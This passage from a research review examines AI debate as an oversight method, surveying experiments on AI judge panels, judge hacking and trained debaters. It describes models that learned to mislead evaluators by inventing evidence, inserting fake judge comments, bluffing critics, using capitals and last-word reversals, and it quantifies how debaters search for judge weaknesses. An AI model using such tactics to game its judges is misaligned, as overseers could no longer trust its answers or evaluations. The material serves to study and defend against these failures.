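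Carro and colleagues found no benefit from discussion after a debate. They put 127 people in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator, who kept the conversation going for 3 to 10 minutes. Accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it, meaning one fewer person was correct. In another version, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models, one assigned to argue for each statement. Their accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which was not a significant change either.

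This is consistent with Klein and Epley. Their groups had heard no arguments before the discussion, whereas these participants had just read three rounds of them. These participants also had no sources to consult, so few could have offered the kind of proof that persuades a majority.

### Panels of AI judges

Panels are much cheaper to run with AI judges, but the judges may be too similar for voting to help. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether 16 small language models could judge answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions as correct or incorrect when given the reference answer. The best model was right 89.55 per cent of the time. Among all possible juries of three drawn from the five best models, the best jury beat that model by only 0.06 percentage points. Three independent judges of about this accuracy would have been right about 97 per cent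 of the time, so the models must have made many of the same mistakes. When models criticised one another's verdicts over several rounds, accuracy fell in every configuration.

Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven AI judges. As in their tests of single models, they instructed each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief. Each belief had a majority of one in half the panels, so voting had little chance to help. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority voting raised accuracy only from 50.5 to 53.8 per cent, which was not significant.

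Forcing the three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0 per cent after the debate to 44.0 per cent after deliberation (*p* = .022). In panels where most judges held the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent, which implies that the other panels hardly improved. When the judges could deliberate without having to agree, accuracy barely changed.

The copies tended to follow the majority. A judge that was outnumbered after the debate changed its answer 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54 and 5 per cent. Outnumbered judges were also more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one (see table).

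| Panel | Outnumbered judges who gave up a right answer (%) | Outnumbered judges who gave up a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8 | 17.7 |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5 | 8.6 |
| 3 mixed judges | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| 7 mixed judges | 11.1 | 27.8 |

Carro and colleagues drew the judges for their mixed panels from five models and gave them different demographic backgrounds. Deliberation raised accuracy in mixed panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent (*p* = .006). In panels of seven copies of the same judge, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, which was not significant. The two changes differed by nearly 9 points, which was highly significant. With panels of three, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

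Part of the mixed panels' gain only recovered accuracy they had lost, because they had been right 61.3 per cent of the time before reading the debate. The experiment can't show whether the different models or the different backgrounds produced the gain. Carro and colleagues also did not test whether mixed panels would do as well by just voting. Increasing panel size from three to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy under any method they compared.

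Several of the models did much better when they weren't told what to believe, so these panels are useful mainly for studying how a group behaves when some members start out mistaken.

### Diverse juries as a defence against judge hacking

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose diverse juries for a different purpose, to limit judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that juries could reduce this risk. A debater that had learned one judge's weakness would have to fool most of a panel whose members have different weaknesses.

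Suppose a debater has 1,000 misleading arguments to choose from, and each judge would fall for 100 of them. If the judges are copies of one model, the same 100 fool the whole panel, however large it is. If their weaknesses are independent, about 28 of the arguments would fool at least two judges out of three, and about 3 would fool at least four out of seven. If no argument fools more than one judge, none will fool a majority.

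The benefit therefore depends on how much the judges' weaknesses overlap. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may still share biases such as the preference for longer arguments. Voudouris and colleagues predict that when judges share a bias, a majority vote will preserve the error, however large the panel. Carro and colleagues saw this in their panels of identical judges.

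Independent judges aren't enough against a debater that can search for arguments that work. If only three arguments in 1,000 succeed, a debater would rarely hit on one by chance, but it needs to find only one that it can reuse. Voudouris and colleagues therefore stress that a jury must hold up against the worst claims a debater could find, not just typical ones. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not test this, because they assigned the statements that the debaters defended.

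Developers could measure the overlap by having debaters argue for known wrong answers and recording which judges they fool. If two judges each make mistakes in 20 per cent of debates, independent judges would both be wrong in 4 per cent. If both are wrong in 15 per cent, the correlation between their errors is

(0.15 − 0.20²)/(0.20 × 0.80) ≈ .69

and adding the second judge brings little protection. The test should use debaters that have had a chance to search for weaknesses, since two judges may make different everyday mistakes and still fall for the same trick.

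When something can mislead all the judges at once, a unanimous verdict may be a warning sign. *When consensus acquits* analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict. The usual theory of juries assumes that judges are independent, so each extra vote to convict makes guilt more likely, but the Sanhedrin's rule makes sense if someone may have gained control of the whole court.

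Suppose each judge of an AI debate is independently right 80 per cent of the time, except that in 5 per cent of debates one side uses a trick that makes every judge choose the wrong answer. With three judges, about 11 per cent of unanimous verdicts are wrong, compared with 1.5 per cent if there were no such trick. The figure rises to 38 per cent with 11 judges and 90 per cent with 23, because panels that large rarely agree unanimously without the trick. On easy questions, judges agree much more often without being tricked, so unanimity would not be a cause for concern. A developer would need to know how often a panel normally splits on similar questions before treating a unanimous verdict as suspicious.

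## What changes when debaters are trained to win

The largest difference between a courtroom and AI debate is that AI debaters can train against their judge. After each debate, training makes whatever won more likely, so exploiting a small, predictable bias in the judge can become the main way to win.

### Average accuracy and accuracy against a trained debater

Suppose a debater with the wrong answer can argue in 20 different styles. The judge falls for one of them, say a string of official-sounding statistics, 81 per cent of the time, and for each of the others 1 per cent. A debater that picks styles at random will fool the judge in 5 per cent of debates ((81 + 19)/20). Someone who tested the judge on these arguments would report that it rejects 95 per cent of wrong answers.

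Of every 100 wins, 81 used the statistics. If training makes the debater copy its winning arguments, then after one round it uses the statistics 81 per cent of the time and fools the judge in about 66 per cent of debates. After a second round it uses them almost always and fools the judge in 81 per cent of debates, even though the judge has not changed.

A debater can gain by choosing among drafts of an argument even if the judge has no consistent bias. If each draft has an independent 5 per cent chance of fooling the judge, and the debater can first test 20 drafts on a copy of the judge, it has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.95²⁰).

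*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI systems that do safety research. If developers train them to produce work that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that reviewers tend to miss.

### Training without an opponent

The clearest evidence about human judges comes from an experiment without debate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to assess the models' work from before and after training. Thirty-five people assessed the answers about passages. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students assessed the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

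The training rewards came from automatic stand-ins for human judgement. For reading, Wen and colleagues used one model that imitated careful judges of the same task and another that imitated ordinary chatbot users. For programming, they had noticed that evaluators usually ran only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. The table shows percentages before and after training.

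| Task | Evaluators' errors, before | Evaluators' errors, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitating careful judges | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, imitating chatbot users | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training. They were still making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

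The trained models became better at defending wrong answers. They invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less often. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models misled people far less often when their answers were wrong, so the flawed reward probably caused the problem. The models are old and small, but the experiment shows that a system can learn to exploit people's weaknesses without training against those people directly.

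Training a model to persuade an AI judge can also make its answers more convincing without making them more correct. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and learn from its verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent. Rewarding correct answers instead slightly improved accuracy without inflating the judge's approval.

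This is an extreme case because Zhou deliberately stopped the model from reasoning before it answered, which kept its accuracy low. If a share *a* of answers is right, and the judge accepts a share *t* of right answers and *f* of wrong ones, then approval exceeds accuracy by

*at* + (1 − *a*)*f* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*f* − *a*(1 − *t*)

Approval can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − *a*, where *a* is accuracy. At 20 per cent accuracy, the gap can be as large as 80 points. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy was about 84 per cent, so the gap could be at most about 16 points, and it was about 9.

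The wrong answers also fooled judges that had taken no part in the training. Even when Zhou required three models from different companies to agree, they accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers, up from 44 per cent before training. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging worked better. The judge then accepted only 1.2 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 71.9 per cent when Zhou just told it to redo the calculation. But the judge could solve about 93 per cent of these problems by itself. This method would help much less when the judge cannot answer the question, which is the situation debate is meant for.

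Training does less damage when the judge is better. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against various fixed judges, in 12 pairings. No pairing raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points on average. With the weakest judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33 to 2 per cent, while the judge came to accept every answer. With the best judge, the model's accuracy stayed at 33 per cent, and the share of answers the judge accepted rose only from 47 to 58 per cent.

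Even that judge accepted a solution whose only error was in the last step, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Wang also trained both models on the true answers. The larger one then improved by about 5 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain, so its lack of progress may not have been due to the judge.

### Training with an opponent

Debate adds an opponent whose reward depends on exposing such mistakes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that, when judges could not see the story being debated, training the debaters made judges 4 percentage points more accurate. Training consultants did not produce a similar gain.

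In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate also improves the answers themselves. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the comparison without debate, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, the same model also learned to play a critic, which argued in at most 150 words that the solution was wrong.

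Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The model learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained these comments when training was 30 per cent complete, and nearly all did when it was 60 per cent complete. The judge's own written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

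With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate recovered

(74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45 per cent

of what the model lost by learning from a judge. The gain in peak accuracy is only about 2 points. The absence of a later collapse is more useful, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

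Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when Kenton and colleagues had instructed it to confirm correct solutions. It found real gaps in the reasoning but also complained about trivial ambiguities in the question. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. In a separate post about the work, Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. They think debate training is likely to result in judge hacking unless the rules restrain the debaters.

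In another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, a critic that had the last word learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. The debaters were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, working on harder problems from a standard mathematics test, and the judge was a much weaker Llama model. In the longer version of the debate, the critic would first say the solution looked right, then reverse itself in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

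The weak judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The proposer's accuracy still kept rising, and ended between the levels reached by training without a critic and training on the true answers. With a stronger judge, the critic developed the same habit more slowly, and the training methods gave similar results. These findings are preliminary because each method was run only once, and Wells and colleagues put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison.

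### Why these results are compatible

| Experiment | Opponent | Effect on the judge | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | None | Accepted more wrong answers | Accuracy stayed at about 20% |
| Kenton and colleagues, without debate | None | Accepted more wrong answers | Accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell |
| Kenton and colleagues, with debate | Critic with a word limit | Verdicts stayed reliable for much longer | Accuracy reached 74.7% and held |
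| Wells and colleagues | Critic with the last word | Rejected more right answers | Accuracy rose |

In the experiments without an opponent, the system that answers the question also learns to manipulate the judge. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic does most of the manipulating, which harms the answers less. A developer using debate this way keeps only the proposer's first answer and discards the criticism.

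The judge can also become less accurate and still give the proposer some training signal, because that signal depends on how differently the judge treats right and wrong answers. The table shows three invented judges who each assess 100 answers, of which 60 are right.

| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Judge's accuracy | Difference in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 72% | 40 points |
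| Misled by a harsh critic | 10% | 2% | 45% | 8 points |
| Misled by a persuasive proposer | 95% | 95% | 59% | 0 points |

The second judge makes the most mistakes, but right answers win five times as often as wrong ones, so the proposer still gains by being right. The third judge is more accurate overall but gives the proposer no reason to prefer a right answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly argues that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that bad reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

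The critic can be too harsh. If it wins every debate, the difference is zero again, and the proposer learns nothing. This may have happened when Kenton and colleagues removed the word limit.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this without retraining any models. It generated many answers and criticisms and selected those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting the answers the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic largely prevented this. Also selecting the most damaging criticisms made almost no further difference.

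In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, however, a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. The results may conflict because choosing the best of up to 20 answers puts much less pressure on the judge than a full training run, during which a proposer could learn to defeat a critic that never changes. Arcadia Alignment's method also cannot detect a trick that the proposer learns on one question and reuses on others, and the main results cover only 28 questions.

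### Irving's proposal for tolerating a judge's mistakes

If trained debaters will find the judge's mistakes, it would help to have rules that still work when the judge is sometimes wrong. Irving proposed such rules in a 2025 post for UK AISI. Irving assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share *ε* of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. The debate breaks the claim into smaller questions for a human judge.

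1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some possible questions as ones the judge may get wrong.
2. The rule may mark no more than a share *ε* of all questions, measured against an agreed collection.
3. If the debate reaches an unmarked question, the judge's answer stands.
4. If it reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
5. Alice wins only if her argument survives these replacements.

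Suppose Alice defends a false claim that depends on a question the judge always gets wrong. Bob can mark that question and supply the right answer without convincing the judge. But Bob can also replace correct answers, so a true claim wins only if Alice has an argument that does not depend on any small set of answers. Irving's result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and he is unsure how well it holds for real systems.

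Bob's rule would be too long to write down because it has to cover every possible question. UK AISI suggests instead using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, taken after the debaters learn the claim but before they start arguing. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the judge, Cliff determines whether it is marked, and the operator then resets Cliff to prevent it from adapting to earlier questions. To check that Cliff keeps to the limit, the operator tests it on a random sample of questions. If *ε* is 1 per cent, Cliff should mark about 10 questions in 1,000. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving does not yet know how to avoid this.

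The choice of the agreed collection causes a deeper problem. Suppose a judge is right about 99 per cent of ordinary questions, but trained debaters steer 60 per cent of debates towards the other 1 per cent. The judge is then right in only 40 per cent of debates. If the limit applies to ordinary questions, Bob can mark every question the judge gets wrong, but Alice will struggle to win with any true claim that depends on one of them. If the limit applies to the questions that come up in debates, the assumption that the judge is wrong only 1 per cent of the time is false.

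A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure *ε* when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could provide better answers for a sample of the questions. He also suggested raising *ε* until the system stops making useful progress, then lowering it slightly. He acknowledged that this bases the limit on usefulness rather than safety.

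The same commenter worried that Bob might be able to block almost anything. For example, questions about one bridge make up far less than 1 per cent of all questions, so if Bob knows the debate is about that bridge, he could mark every relevant question. Alice could not then prove that the bridge is safe, even if it is.

The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* similarly depend on two numbers that each user must supply: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Error rates measured in ordinary use would be too low if the AI system can choose which claims to make.

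Prover-estimator debate guards against mistakes by requiring stable arguments, which a few errors cannot overturn. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob can enforce this requirement because he wins if he shows that Alice's argument is too fragile. If Alice says that 50 out of 99 published papers support her claim, she loses because one mistake would change the majority. If she says that two-thirds do, as in the earlier drug example, and her claim is false, Bob can pick one of the supposedly favourable papers at random and have at least a one in four chance that it does not really support her claim.

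Bob may have to repeat this step several times before he reaches a question simple enough for a person to answer. With three such steps, his chance of ending on a false claim is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. About 190 repeated debates would give him a 95 per cent chance of doing so at least once. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only returns answers.

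Their guarantee concerns finding the false claim, and the judge still has to recognise it as false. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single AI system can prove some results without an opponent if those results still hold when a few answers are wrong. It suggests rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority view. As with any panel of judges, this does not remove a bias that most people share.

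### What jury research can predict

Jury research identifies weaknesses to test, some of which have already appeared in debate training. Jurors rely on an expert's apparent authority when the testimony is hard to follow, and the model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic learned to use authoritative language. Readers trust longer explanations more, and the unrestricted critic won by writing at length.

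Other tactics would have been harder to predict from jury research. Mock jurors trusted a loud, very confident expert less than a calmer one, yet AI critics learned to use bold type and capital letters, which swayed weak judges. Another tactic, inserting remarks that appear to come from the judge, has no courtroom equivalent. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make "alien mistakes", unlike human ones, that reviewers may not know to look for.

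Jury experiments also cannot measure how badly a trained debater could exploit a weakness. The robbery trial described earlier, for example, shows only what happened when researchers made a witness sound more certain. A debater could try thousands of wordings, exploit several biases at once and adapt its argument to the question.

If testers choose misleading arguments without searching for the judge's weaknesses, even a large test can miss the ones that would succeed. If a judge detects all 300 misleading arguments in a random sample, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such arguments would succeed. A debater trained to win may still find one of them.

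The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests a more useful role for research on human judges. They studied how evaluators worked, built an automated imitation of them, trained a model against it, and tested the result on real people. The imitation's verdicts agreed with people's almost as closely as people agreed with one another (correlations of .59 and .63). Psychologists could do the same for debate by building a simulated judge from a finding about jurors, training debaters against it, and checking whether the winning arguments also fool people. This would give only a minimum estimate of the danger, since a different debater might find more misleading arguments. Voudouris and colleagues argue more generally that researchers have paid too little attention to the human judgements on which AI training depends.

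### The last word

A critic that speaks last has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to everything the proposer has said, and nobody can correct a false attack. The obvious response is to let the proposer reply, which Fluet and Lanzi's model of court cases also supports.

Kenton and colleagues found that letting the proposer reply to the critic helped a weakened judge but made no difference with the normal one. They weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed often, sometimes inventing quotations from the solution. Adding a reply brought accuracy almost back to the level the normal judge reached without a reply. The replies were not especially good, as the proposer also learned to use capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

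Arcadia Alignment found that adding a reply from the proposer improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. The reply also gives the last word to the proposer, whose answer the developer keeps. If a misleading reply wins, training rewards both the reply and the wrong answer.

Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time. Neither side could then respond to the other's last speech, but either could still introduce a new false claim. A rule against new objections in the final statement would prevent the late reversals they saw, provided the critic also had to state its position at the start and keep to it.

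### Penalties for false criticism

Telling critics to be honest is unlikely to work if dishonest critics win more often, as Kenton and colleagues found they do. Wells and colleagues propose changing the reward instead, so that a critic receives a large penalty when the proposer shows that its criticism is spurious.

The right penalty depends on how well the judge can recognise spurious criticism. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and conceding is worth nothing. A false criticism persuades the judge with probability *f* and incurs a penalty of *c* points with probability *s*. Making it pays on average when

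*f* − *sc* > 0

If *f* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.2, the penalty must exceed 1.5 points to deter false criticism. Valid criticism will sometimes incur the penalty too. If valid criticism wins 70 per cent of the time and incurs the penalty 10 per cent of the time, an honest critic will stay silent once the penalty exceeds 7 points. Any penalty between 1.5 and 7 points therefore deters false criticism without silencing valid criticism.

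Now suppose the subject is so difficult that false criticism wins 60 per cent of the time, and false and valid criticism each incur the penalty 15 per cent of the time. The penalty must then be between 4 and about 4.7 points to deter false criticism without deterring valid criticism. If the judge cannot tell the two apart at all, no penalty can do this. A penalty works best when someone can settle independently whether the criticism is valid, for example by running a program on the input that supposedly crashes it.

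Developers could also reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict on questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues tried this, and the critic improved only slowly, although it could learn to recognise wrong solutions when they trained it to classify them directly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn what would persuade it.

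Developers may not need an honest critic if they discard what it writes. Kenton and colleagues compare their critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and they accept that it may lie. But in their experiment, the model that gave the final answers also played the critic, so it had learned to bluff. They measured its accuracy on mathematics and left the effect of debate training on deception in other settings to future work.
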